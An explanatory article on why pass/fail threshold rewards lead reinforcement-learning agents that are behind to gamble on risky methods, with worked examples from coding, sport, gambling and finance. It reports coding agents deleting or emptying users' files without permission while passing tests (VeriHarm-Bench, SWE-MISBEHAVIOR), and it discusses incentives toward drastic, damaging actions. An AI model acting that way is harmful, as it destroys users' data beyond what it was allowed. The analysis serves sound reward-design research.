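# Pass/fail rewards and risk-taking by reinforcement learners that are behind

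## What a pass/fail reward is, and what it means to be behind

A pass/fail reward is a score with two values, one for success and one for everything else. Developers often train software agents on such scores, and an agent that is likely to fail can then do best by taking risks. For example, a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, might have an hour left to repair a program. The repair counts only if it passes all ten automatic tests. The agent has a modest fix that passes eight and sees no way to make it pass the other two. It could instead rewrite the faulty module from scratch, which might pass all ten tests or break the program and pass none.

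Someone who had to use the program afterwards would probably choose the fix. But if the agent gets a reward of 1 for ten passes and 0 for anything less, the fix gets it the same reward as a ruined program would, so the rewrite is the better choice if it has any chance of working.

### How rewards shape behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a score called the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first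 the thermostat acts at random, but over many episodes it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because that earns more reward.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is what the model writes next. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the model during training. Sampling is random, so sixteen rollouts on one programming problem usually give sixteen different programs. The expected reward of a policy is its average reward over all the rollouts it could produce, each weighted by its probability. Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximize this average, which it estimates from batches of rollouts.

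In Lambert's description, the update takes the direction of parameter change that makes an action more likely and multiplies it by a number for how well the action turned out. A positive number makes the action more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Most algorithms first subtract a baseline from this number, often the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, so that it measures success relative to the usual result.

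Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, sampled sixteen programs per problem. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and two of the sixteen programs pass. Subtracting the average reward of 2/16, or 0.125, gives each success +0.875 and each failure −0.125 (some algorithms then rescale these values). A program that passed eight tests out of ten gets the same −0.125 as one that crashed on the first line. If all sixteen fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

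Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that the simplest form of this training, on a pass/fail reward, amounts to collecting attempts, discarding the failures, and training the model to imitate the rest. A lucky success counts as much as a skilful one, but luck doesn't repeat reliably, so over many rollouts the updates favour whatever succeeds most often. They only push in that direction, so an agent that maximises expected reward is an idealisation, and real training may stop well short of it.

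### Performance and reward

The tests in the opening case are unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of code on a chosen input and check the result. A test of a sorting function, for example, might supply 3, 1, 2 and check for 1, 2, 3. Each test either passes or fails, and a developer can build different rewards from a set of these outcomes. The all-tests reward is 1 if every unit test passes and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed. The agent's modest fix earns 0 under the all-tests reward and 0.8 under the pass-rate reward.

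Performance is the underlying quantity an agent achieves, such as tests passed, points scored or wealth, and reward is what the agent earns for it. Very different performances can earn the same reward. In Lambert's thermostat example, a room at 73°F and a room at 95°F both earn zero.

Performance in this sense is still a measure that a person chose, and it can be a poor one. One problem in Li and colleagues' experiments was to find, for each cell in a grid, the remainder when the product of all the other numbers is divided by 12,345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous integer, then divided it by the number in each cell. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, but no small repair would have made its approach fast enough.

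### Spread, and the shape of a payoff

Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean, so it measures how widely they are spread. For example, two methods might both pass five tests out of ten on average. One always passes five, so its variance is 0. The other passes all ten or none with equal probability, so every outcome is five tests from the mean and its variance is 25. A variance-seeking agent prefers the option with the wider spread, even if its average is somewhat lower.

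Which of the two methods earns more depends on the payoff, the rule that turns performance into reward. If the payoff is one point per test passed, both methods earn 5 on average. If it is one point for each test passed beyond the fifth, the steady method earns nothing, while the gamble earns 5 or 0, an average of 2.5. This payoff is convex, which means a gamble is worth at least as much as getting its average outcome for certain. If the payoff is instead one point per test passed up to the fifth and nothing after that, the steady method earns 5 and the gamble again averages 2.5. This payoff is concave, which means a gamble is worth at most as much as getting its average outcome for certain.

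A threshold reward jumps when performance reaches a set level and is flat on either side, so over its whole range it is usually neither convex nor concave. If the threshold is five tests, the steady method earns 1 every time and the gamble averages a half. Raising the threshold to six reverses the ranking, because the steady method then earns 0 every time while the gamble still averages a half.

The all-tests reward is a special case because its threshold is the maximum score, ten out of ten. No agent can score above that threshold, so no agent has a margin above it to protect. The reward is convex over the whole range from zero to ten, and caution helps only an agent that can already pass every test.

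The jump at the threshold creates the incentive to gamble, and having only two reward values is not enough to create it. Russo describes a pass/fail reward without a threshold. It scales performance to between 0 and 1, then labels the attempt a success with exactly that probability. An attempt that passes eight tests of ten then earns 1 with probability 0.8. Its expected reward equals its performance, so an agent gains nothing by gambling. Russo compares this with a threshold in a calculation with a hundred invented options. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, with outcomes bunched near the extremes, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Learning from outcomes above a moderately high threshold finds the reliable option faster than learning from the random labels. But a threshold that is too high favours volatile options with poor averages, and performance falls below where it started. The example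 doesn't show how often developers choose thresholds that high.

### Being behind

An agent is behind when the safest method available from its current state will probably miss the threshold. The coding agent is behind with eight of ten tests passing. It would not be behind if the pass mark were eight, and it might not be if it had ten hours instead of one, because it might then find the last two faults by patient work. Whether an agent is behind depends on its position, the threshold, the time left and the available methods, so the term doesn't describe the quality of the work so far.

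In *R2L*, Farhi (2025) considers an agent that maximises the probability that its total reward over an episode exceeds a threshold. To treat this as ordinary reinforcement learning, Farhi adds to the state how much reward the agent still needs. The example is a traveller who wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget, regardless of the average journey time. Farhi presents the objective as a way to get reliability, and it is when the budget is comfortable, because the traveller's best choice is then the road with predictable traffic. When the budget is too short for that road, the best choice is a road that is usually jammed but occasionally clear.

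### Neutral towards risk in reward, seeking it in performance

Like the traveller, an agent under ordinary training has no preference for risk itself. It maximises expected reward, so it is risk-neutral in its reward, comparing averages and ignoring the spread around them. Researchers can change this by changing the objective. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses an objective with an adjustable parameter β. For small β, this objective is approximately the average total reward plus β/2 times its variance. A positive β produces agents that seek risk, a negative β produces agents that avoid it, and as β shrinks to zero the objective becomes the standard one.

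The coding agent's risk-taking therefore comes from the threshold. Reward is not proportional to performance there, so an agent that is neutral towards risk in its reward can seek risk in its performance. The rest of the theory depends on this point. It also means that making the agent averse to risk in its reward may not reduce its risk-taking.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason. With a reward of 0 or 1, expected reward equals the probability of success, q, which also fixes the rest of the reward's distribution, including its spread. The exponential objective becomes (1/β) log(1 − q + q·e^β), which rises with q whether β is positive or negative, so the most risk-averse and most risk-seeking settings both choose the method most likely to pass. Subtracting a heavy penalty for variance does change the choice, but perversely. With a penalty of twice the variance,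 a method with a 30% chance of passing scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is worse than the 0 for certain failure. That agent would keep the modest fix, but it would score a program that passed nothing just as highly.

Some tasks can only be passed or failed. The answer to an arithmetic question, for example, is right or wrong, with no partial credit. Two methods with the same chance of being right then have the same spread of performance, so if one is called "higher variance", the term must refer to spread in something else, such as the compute used or the damage done along the way. The reward does not measure that spread. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every policy that always passes earns the same maximum reward, whether it repeats one valid output or produces all of them. If some of those outputs use little compute and do no harm while others are ruinous,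 a pass/fail reward favours neither kind.

### Damage that the reward leaves out

Unpriced damage is harm an agent causes that does not lower its reward. People often confuse it with the effect of the pass/fail threshold, but either can occur without the other.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent does damage that the test doesn't detect. A user asks for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without appending the same content again on a second run. The agent's script merges the files and then empties the source file, so a second run has nothing to append. The merged file is correct and the test passes, but the user has lost the contents of a file that the agent had no permission to change. The agent wasn't behind, and it didn't gamble on passing the test.

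On the benchmark, frontier agents completed 95% of tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm that a second, hidden test checked for. These rates don't describe everyday work, because the benchmark's 150 tasks were selected from 1,046 produced by a search for small wording changes that led an agent to both pass and cause harm. The agents in the final evaluation were not used in that search, so the result does show that the effect of these wordings carries over from one model to another.

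Other benchmarks have the same gap. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* that established coding benchmarks mostly score whether the task succeeded, and so miss altered files and damaged environments. They counted these directly. On file-management tasks, one open-source agent framework running GPT-5 deleted files without being asked in 24% of cases. On code-writing tasks the same combination deleted none, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Neither benchmark measures the effects of training, but both are relevant here because a developer who turned this kind of task test into a reward would leave the same damage unpenalized.

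In the opening case, the rewrite can involve both effects. If it fails, ten tests fail instead of two, but the agent loses nothing because the all-tests reward is flat below its threshold. Suppose the rewrite might also wipe a table of customer records that no test reads. The reward doesn't count that damage. Changing the reward one piece at a time separates the two effects. Under the pass-rate reward, the fix earns 0.8 and a long-shot rewrite is no longer attractive, but there is still no penalty for wiping the records, so the agent would wipe them if that let it pass one more test. If the all-tests reward stays and a large penalty for lost records is subtracted, the agent has a reason to leave the table alone, but it still prefers a rewrite that endangers only the tests.

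The two may well compound, since an agent that is behind has reason to try drastic methods, and drastic methods plausibly do more damage. The shape of the reward alone can't establish that they do more damage, because that depends on the methods.

Evidence on how decision-makers behave near a threshold comes from option holders, insolvent firms, experiments on animals and people who must reach a target, and Go programs scored only on winning. For language models, the evidence comes from training experiments and incident reports.

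## Why one pass/fail decision favours the riskier option when failure is likely

In the opening case, the agent's safe method was certain to miss the threshold. More often, the safe method also has some chance of passing, so the agent has to compare the two methods' chances. Each chance depends on how far the method's average falls below the threshold and how widely its results vary. If performance follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), one formula gives the chance of passing from these two quantities.

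### When performance follows a bell curve

Suppose a method's performance has mean m and standard deviation s. The agent passes if its performance is at least T.

Subtracting m from the performance and dividing by s gives a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and spread 1 whatever the method. The agent passes when this variable is at least (T − m)/s. The bell curve is symmetric, so that is exactly as likely as the variable being at most (m − T)/s. Therefore

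chance of passing = Φ((m − T)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

Φ rises with z, so the agent's best method is the one with the highest z = (m − T)/s. If m is below T, z is negative, and a larger spread raises it towards zero, which increases the chance of passing. If m is above T, z is positive, and a larger spread lowers it towards zero, which reduces the chance. If m equals T, the chance is one half for any spread.

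For example, a careful method might have mean 60 and spread 5, and a risky method mean 50 and spread 20. Their chances of passing at different thresholds are:

| Threshold | Careful method | Risky method |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 84.1% | 40.1% |
| 60 | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| 65 | 15.9% | 22.7% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 80 | 0.003% | 6.7% |

At a threshold of 70, the careful method's average is 10 points short, which is two of its standard deviations. The risky method's average is 20 points short, but this is only one of its standard deviations, so it passes about seven times as often. At a threshold of 55, the careful method's average is one standard deviation above the threshold, while the risky method's is still slightly below it.

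The two methods are equally good at a threshold of about 63.3, where their values of z are equal. The risky method is better at any higher threshold. Between 60 and 63.3 the agent is behind but should still use the careful method, because the risky method's extra spread doesn't make up for its average being ten points lower. If both methods averaged 60, the risky method would be better at any threshold above 60.

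The same comparison gives the lowest average at which the risky method is worth using. When the careful method's average is below the threshold, a method with four times the spread can average up to four times as far below it and still pass as often. At a threshold of 70, the careful method is 10 points short, so a method with spread 20 is worth using if it averages more than 30. At 62, the careful method is only 2 points short, so the risky method would need to average more than 54. When the careful method's average is above the threshold, the risky method needs a higher average than the careful one. At a threshold of 55, the careful method has a margin of 5 points, so a method with spread 20 would need a margin of 20 points, or an average of 75, to pass as often.

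The rule is familiar from sport, where the threshold is the opponent's score. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, divides the gap between two teams' average scores by the combined spread of those scores, and recommends the strategy that makes this ratio highest. For a team that expects to lose, he writes, the best strategy is sometimes "the one that leads, on average, to a worse loss". In one example, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, and its opponent makes 55% of its two-point shots. Switching to three-pointers lowers the team's average by 10% and raises its variance by 90%. The switch improves the team's chance of winning once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession it has left, or roughly eight points with twenty possessions to go. With a smaller deficit the team is still the underdog, but switching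 lowers its chance of winning.

A team in the lead should do the reverse. Skinner argues that it should give the opponent one certain point rather than a 50% chance of two, because the average is the same and a comeback is less likely. These are calculations of what a team should do, based on simplified success rates, and they don't describe what coaches actually do. Skinner and Goldman (2015) note in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* that a team usually maximises its chance of winning by scoring as many points as possible on average, and that the exceptions come mainly late in a game.

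### What any gamble can achieve

The incentive to gamble doesn't depend on performance following a bell curve. A more general argument requires only that performance cannot fall below zero, as with the number of tests passed.

Suppose an agent's average score is m, the threshold is T, and the agent passes with probability p. Every passing attempt scores at least T and every failing attempt scores at least zero, so m is at least p × T, and p is at most m/T. This is Markov's inequality. For example, an agent that passes eight of ten tests on average can't pass all ten more than 80% of the time, whatever method it uses.

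A gamble with two outcomes reaches this limit. The agent gets exactly T with probability m/T and zero otherwise, which keeps its average at m. The gamble never produces performance above T or between zero and T, neither of which earns extra reward. A bell curve produces a lot of both. If its average is below T, widening the curve raises the chance of passing towards 50% but never beyond it. With an average of 60 and a threshold of 70, the two-outcome gamble passes about 86% of the time.

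The limit is easier to see on a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The threshold reward is zero until performance reaches T, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. The graph is convex from zero up to and including T. A taut string laid over the graph from the bottom left corner would rise in a straight line to the point at T where the reward first equals 1, then run level. This is the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve lying on or above the reward. Its height at m is m/T below the threshold and 1 from there on.

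Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, prove the general version of this for a worker whose pay depends on output. The worker first sees what the output will be, and can then add any random noise that leaves its average unchanged. Wherever the payoff lies below its concave envelope, the worker can gamble to earn the envelope's height on average, but no more. Their example is a chief executive who learns in advance that earnings will miss a quarterly target, and then cuts maintenance or research. This usually makes the company look better but occasionally causes a serious loss, which is roughly how the two-outcome gamble behaves when m is close to T.

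The vertical distance between the payoff and the envelope is the agent's gain in expected reward from a fair gamble. With ten tests and the all-tests reward, the gain is 0.1 for an agent sure to pass one test and 0.8 for an agent sure to pass eight. An agent that narrowly misses passing all ten therefore gains the most from a fair gamble, but it also has the most working code to lose. An agent that can already pass all ten gains nothing.

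Few real gambles are fair, but the agent in the opening case doesn't need a fair one. Under a pass/fail reward, the rewrite is still the better choice even if it passes every test only one time in a hundred and none otherwise, for an average of a tenth of a test compared with eight for the modest fix.

For the all-tests reward, the envelope is a straight line from zero tests to ten, which is the pass-rate reward. An agent that could take any fair gamble would therefore earn the same average under either reward, but under the pass-rate reward it would do so without gambling. Barron and his colleagues similarly conclude that, since a worker will gamble to turn any payoff into its envelope, the employer does at least as well by paying the envelope directly. A worker with no aversion to risk should then get pay that rises in a straight line with output. The argument assumes that gambling is no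 burden to the worker. When adding spread is a burden, the best pay can curve upwards a little without setting off any gambling.

The limit of m/T also depends on performance never falling below zero. If it could fall as low as −L, the limit would be (m + L)/(T + L). With an average of 60, a threshold of 70 and a floor of −1,000, an agent could pass 99% of the time by accepting about a 1% chance of scoring −1,000. The number of tests passed can't be negative, but if performance is measured in money, the floor depends on how much the agent can lose and whose money it is.

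### Two reward values without a threshold

Russo's random labels were one example of a reward with two values and no threshold. A developer could create another with ordinary unit tests by grading on one chosen at random. Suppose that after the agent submits its program, the developer randomly draws one of the ten tests and gives a reward of 1 if the program passes it and 0 if not. The expected reward is then the fraction of tests the program passes. The modest fix passes eight tests, so its expected reward is 0.8. A rewrite with a 20% chance of passing all ten tests and an 80% chance of passing none has an expected reward of 0.2.

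The agent must not know which test will decide its reward until it has finished. Otherwise, it would have a reason to pass that test and neglect the other nine. The method also adds noise, because two equally good programs will often get different rewards.

Adding intermediate reward values doesn't remove the incentive to gamble if the reward still jumps at thresholds. Suppose the reward is 0 for passing fewer than five tests, a half for five to nine, and 1 for all ten. The modest fix, which passes eight tests, now earns a half. A rewrite that passes all ten tests 60% of the time and none otherwise earns 0.6 on average, so the agent should still choose the rewrite, even though it passes only six tests on average.

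In many reinforcement learning problems, the agent collects a reward at every step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a factor γ (gamma). Abraham, in *Reducing Scalar Rewards to Binary Success*, proves that any such problem whose rewards have fixed limits can be converted into one with no rewards and a single success or failure. At each step the episode ends with probability 1 − γ, and a weighted coin then decides the result. If rewards lie between −10 and 10, ending on a step with a reward of 6 gives an 80% chance of success, and ending on a step with a reward of −10 gives none. The overall chance of success is then a half plus a positive constant times the original expected reward, so the policy that succeeds most often is the one that was best in the original problem. If gambling didn't help the agent in the original problem, it doesn't help after the conversion, even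 though the agent can now only succeed or fail.

### Paying people in lottery tickets

Experimenters have used this idea with human subjects for decades. In 1961 the statistician C. A. Smith proposed paying subjects in lottery tickets. Roth and Malouf independently proposed the same method in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* (1979) and used it.

Experimenters wanted to test theories of bargaining that start from each player's utility, a number for how much the player values an outcome. Utility is hard to observe when the payment is money, because people differ in how much they dislike risk. Roth and Schoumaker (1982) describe the solution in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*. Two players bargained over how to divide a set of lottery tickets, and a player who got 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a fixed prize and otherwise won nothing.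 Because each player could only win the prize or nothing, the experimenters could set the utility of the prize at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. A player's expected utility was then the share of tickets they held. Changing the prize changed only the scale on which the player's utility was measured.

Grading on one randomly chosen test works the same way. Each test the agent passes is one ticket, and the developer draws the winning ticket. Every extra ticket raises the agent's chance of reward by the same amount, so the agent should maximise the average number of tests it passes and ignore the spread.

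Whether people behave like this is in dispute. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, offered 119 subjects tokens that were each worth a 1% chance of winning five euros. In one task the subjects chose among four coin tosses:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 tokens | 38 tokens | 38 |
| 2 | 52 tokens | 28 tokens | 40 |
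| 3 | 72 tokens | 16 tokens | 44 |
| 4 | 84 tokens | 0 tokens | 42 |

Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should choose the third option, but only 34% did. In a second task, only 17% chose as the theory predicts. The 34% was slightly higher than in three comparable experiments in the same laboratory that paid in money, and the 17% was within the range of five others, so Oechssler and Sofianos concluded that the tokens made no noticeable difference. The evidence conflicts, because Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013) had found a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality with lottery tickets. The theory requires people to prefer a higher chance of the prize and to treat a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the combined odds. People plausibly fail the second requirement. Standard reinforcement learning does not involve this step, because its objective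 is already the average reward over many rollouts.

### Why −1 for failure changes nothing

Punishing failure instead of giving it zero reward, for example by changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1, doesn't remove the incentive to take risks. If the reward is a for success and b for failure, the expected reward is b + (a − b)p, where p is the chance of passing. As long as a is greater than b, this rises with p, so the agent's best method is still the one most likely to pass.

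In the bell-curve example with a threshold of 70, the careful and risky methods have expected rewards of 0.023 and 0.159 when failure gives 0 and success gives 1. With −1 for failure and +1 for success, the expected rewards are −0.954 and −0.683. With −100 for failure and +1 for success, they are about −97.7 and −84.0. The risky method has the higher expected reward in all three cases because the careful method almost always fails too and receives the same penalty.

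Using −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 also barely changes the training updates. In the earlier example of two passes in sixteen rollouts, the average reward becomes −0.75, so each success gets +1.75 and each failure −0.25. Both are twice their values under 0 and 1, and algorithms that rescale the values afterwards remove that difference. The change can matter if the algorithm subtracts no baseline, because failures then push the policy away from what it did instead of having no effect, but the best policy is the same. It can also matter if later rewards count for less, because the agent then has a reason to delay a penalty.

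A penalty changes the choice only if some failures are exempt. In the opening case, suppose the rewrite has a 20% chance of passing all ten tests and otherwise breaks the program so that it passes none. If every failure carries a penalty of 1, the modest fix earns −1 and the rewrite earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the rewrite is still better. If only a broken program carries a penalty, c, the fix earns 0 and the rewrite earns 0.2 − 0.8c, so the fix is better when c is more than 0.25. For a rewrite with success probability p, the break-even penalty is p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% and 9 when p is 90%.

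Letting the agent stop has the same effect. If the agent earns 1 for passing, −1 for a failed submission, and 0 for reporting that it couldn't finish, it should submit only when it has a better than even chance of passing. The penalty now matters because the agent can avoid it without passing.

Damage that the pass/fail reward ignores needs its own penalty. Suppose the risky method in the bell-curve example also deletes customer records in 5% of attempts, and the careful method never does. At a threshold of 70, the risky method passes 13.6 percentage points more often. A penalty of c for each deletion lowers its average reward by 0.05c, so the two methods have equal average rewards when c is 0.136/0.05, or about 2.7 times the reward for passing. In general, this multiple is the difference in the chance of passing divided by the difference in the chance of harm.

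That formula makes it hard for a developer to choose the penalty in advance. If the developer detects only half the deletions, the penalty has to double to 5.4. Rarer harms also need larger penalties, so if the deletions happen in 1% of attempts instead of 5%, the penalty has to be 13.6. The right penalty also depends on how far behind the agent is. At a threshold of 65, the risky method's advantage is smaller and the break-even penalty is about 1.4, so a penalty of 2 would be enough at 65 but too small at 70. The penalty also has to apply to successful attempts, since in the *VeriHarm-Bench* case the agent emptied the user's file and passed the test.

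### Conditions for the argument

The argument assumes that the agent has a riskier option that can reach the threshold, because variance alone doesn't help. A method that passes either eight of the ten tests or none, with equal probability, has a variance of 16 but never passes all ten. Under the all-tests reward, it therefore earns the same as a method that always passes eight. If every available method is sure to fail, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them, including the harmless ones.

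The agent must also have a fair idea of its odds. At a threshold of 65, the risky method passes 22.7% of the time and the careful one 15.9%. If the risky method's spread were 10 instead of 20, it would pass only 6.7% of the time, and an agent that chose it after misjudging the spread would have cut its chance of passing by more than half. Such a mistake does no harm only when the careful method has no chance of passing, because then any chance is an improvement.

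Training updates favour whatever passes, so a model doesn't need to estimate odds explicitly, but some of its attempts must pass. If a risky strategy works once in a hundred attempts, sixteen rollouts that all use it have only about a 15% chance of including a success. If the model uses it in one rollout out of sixteen, the strategy will succeed about once in 1,600 rollouts.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an example of a reward this sparse. Researchers trained a model on medical questions and scored each answer against a list of criteria. Under a pass/fail version of the reward, only 21 of 6,000 answers earned anything. All 21 had the maximum score, while answers that scored 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88 out of 1 earned zero. The training compared answers in groups of six, so the model could learn from at most 21 of about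 1,000 groups. A reward like this encourages a model to gamble but gives it almost no chance to learn which gambles work.

Some training algorithms give more weight to rare successes. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes one, MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the success probability q. The logarithm rises with q, so it ranks methods for any single task in the same order as q does. But the update weights each success by 1/q, so a success on a task that the model passes 1% of the time counts a hundred times as much as it otherwise would. If the rare successes on a task come from risky methods, this weighting could teach the model those methods faster.

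Finally, more spread does not always raise the chance of winning. If a subject in the token experiment needed at least 50 tokens to win the prize, the second, third and fourth options would each win half the time, so the extra spread of the fourth would not help. If the subject needed 80 tokens, only the fourth could win. If 35 were enough, the first option would win every time.

The bell-curve formula can mislead an agent about which option is more likely to succeed when it has only one attempt. Skinner gives the example of an American football team that can throw a short pass, which gains 10 yards with probability 0.25, or a very long one, which gains 50 yards with probability 0.02. If the team needs 8 yards on its last play, the short pass is more likely to succeed, but the formula favours the long one. The short pass averages 2.5 yards with a standard deviation of about 4.3, which gives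 a z of −1.3, while the long pass averages 1 yard with a standard deviation of 7, which gives a z of −1.0. Skinner warns that the formula is unreliable for one-off plays and recommends it only when the team will use each play more than about five times. With 40 yards to go, the long pass is the better choice, despite its 2% chance, because the short pass can't gain enough yards.

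## Many decisions with a target and a deadline

The agents so far have each made a single choice, but most agents make a series of choices and see the result of each before making the next. Their distance from the threshold and the time they have left keep changing, so the same reward can lead an agent to gamble at one moment and play safe at the next.

### A gambler with four plays

A gambler has $2 and can play a game four times. On each play she bets any whole number of dollars, up to what she has. With probability 0.4 she wins an amount equal to her bet, and otherwise she loses the bet. She needs at least $6 at the end, and finishing with $5 is no better for her than finishing with nothing.

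The way to solve this is to start from the last play and work backwards, a method called dynamic programming. With one play left she can reach $6 only if she has at least $3, and her chance is then 0.4. With two plays left, she can judge each bet by where it might leave her. If she has $2 and bets $1, she has a 0.4 chance of moving to $3, where her chance is 0.4, so her overall chance is 0.16. If she has $5 and bets $1, she either reaches $6 immediately or drops to $4 with one play left, so her chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Going back one more play in the same way gives her best chance in every position:

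| Money | 1 play left | 2 plays left | 3 plays left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 |
| $2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| $3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.496 |
| $5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

She starts with $2 and four plays. If she bets both dollars, she reaches $4 with probability 0.4. From there her chance of reaching the target is 0.496, so her overall chance is 0.4 × 0.496 = 0.1984. Betting $1 gives her the same chance, 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.064 = 0.1984. Both are better than sitting out the first play, which leaves her with a chance of 0.16.

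If she never bets, she keeps her $2 and is certain to fail. If she bets both dollars first and then plays as well as possible, she ends with nothing about 74% of the time, with $2 about 6% of the time, and with $6 about 20% of the time. Her average final wealth is $1.31, which is 69 cents less than she started with. Each dollar she bets loses 20 cents on average, so someone who wanted the highest average wealth would never bet.

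How much risk she should take depends on how much money she has and how many plays are left. Once she has $6 she should stop, because another bet could only hurt her. If she has $2 and one play left, she can't reach $6, so she has no reason to keep her $2 rather than throw it away.

### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a general result about such games in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). In their basic case, there is no deadline, and a gambler wants to reach a fixed sum before going broke. On each play she can bet any amount she has, and she either wins that amount, with the same probability every time, or loses it. If that probability is one half or less, no strategy gives her a better chance of reaching her goal than bold play, which means betting everything she has, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. When the odds are against her, bold play still loses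 money on average.

Without a deadline, the gambler with $2 reaches $6 about 21.1% of the time by bold play and 12.0% of the time by betting $1 at a time. She always ends with either $6 or nothing, so her average final wealth is $6 times her chance of success. She loses an average of 20 cents per dollar bet, so her chance is highest when she bets as little in total as possible. Her bets total about $3.68 on average with bold play and $6.39 with $1 bets.

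Bold play is also one of the best strategies in the four-play game. The deadline lowers her chance of reaching the target only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.8%.

When the odds are good and there is no deadline, small bets are better than large ones. If the gambler wins each play with probability 0.6, bold play succeeds 47.4% of the time, $1 bets succeed 60.9% of the time, and ten-cent bets succeed 99.97% of the time. A short deadline makes large bets better again. With four plays at the same odds, a gambler who bets $1 at a time must win all four, which happens 13.0% of the time. Bold play succeeds 44.6% of the time, and no other strategy does better. An agent can therefore have reason to gamble because its options are bad or because it is short of time.

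### Reaching a wealth target by a fixed date

An investor who must reach a certain wealth by a certain date has the same problem, except that she can change her bet at any moment. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, worked out the policy that gives her the best chance. In the simplest case, she divides her money between a safe asset and one stock with constant volatility. Her best policy is then equivalent to buying a binary option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the stock is above a set price on a set date and nothing otherwise. She can replicate the option by continually adjusting her stock holding so that her wealth always equals the option's value.

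The standard option-pricing formula gives the amount of stock. To keep it simple, suppose the interest rate is zero. Let b be her target, x her current wealth, σ the stock's volatility per year, and τ the number of years left. She should hold

stock = b × φ(d) / (σ√τ), where d = Φ⁻¹(x/b).

Here Φ is the same function as in the bell-curve formula, Φ⁻¹ reverses it, and φ(d) is the height of the bell curve at d. For a target of $100 and a volatility of 20% a year, the formula gives these holdings:

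| Wealth | One year left | Three months left | One week left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $88 | $175 | $633 |
| $50 | $199 | $399 | $1,438 |
| $90 | $88 | $175 | $633 |
| $99 | $13 | $27 | $96 |

An investor with $50 and a year left should borrow $149 to hold $199 of stock. If she still has $50 a week before the deadline, she should hold stock worth nearly 29 times her wealth, so a fall of about 3.5% in the stock would wipe out her wealth if she didn't sell on the way down. Her holding grows without limit as the deadline approaches, as long as her wealth is still between zero and the target. When she reaches the target, φ(d) is zero and she sells all her stock.

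The formula does not include the stock's average rate of growth because, as Browne shows, that rate affects the chance of success but not the best policy. If the stock has no tendency to rise, the investor with $50 reaches $100 exactly half the time. This equals the limit of m/T from the one-decision case, which no fair gamble can exceed. If the stock's average return is 8% a year and she has a year left, her chance is about 66%.

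In the model, she trades continuously, so she can always cut her holding before her wealth falls below zero. A real investor who trades once a day, or whose stock drops suddenly, could owe far more than $50.

### Why the agent must know how far it has to go

Researchers usually describe a problem with many decisions as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. If the aim is the highest average total reward, the agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to the total whatever it does next.

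An agent that aims to exceed a threshold can't ignore the rewards it has already received. Farhi's traveller might reach the same junction with twenty minutes left on one day and five on another. An agent that knew only its location would have to take the same road both times, so Farhi's state also includes the reward still needed. The gambler's state doesn't need this addition, because her wealth determines both what she can bet and how far she is from $6.

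With this addition, the gambler's backward method works for any such problem with a fixed number of steps. Let V(n, s, g) be the agent's best chance of success with n steps left, in state s, when it still needs a reward of g. If an action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the agent then needs g − r and has n − 1 steps left. So V(n, s, g) is the highest average of V(n − 1, s′, g − r) that any available action gives. When no steps are left, V is 1 if g is zero or less and 0 otherwise.

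The drawback is that the agent needs a separate answer for every amount it might still need. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) reviews how hard such problems are. One example is finding a strategy that reaches a destination within a given time in more than half of all attempts. The running time of known algorithms for this can grow with the numerical size of the time limit, and the problem is PSPACE-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast general method to exist. Finding the strategy with the best average is much easier. Good play near a threshold may therefore be hard to compute exactly, even when the theory describes it precisely.

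### Switching between policies

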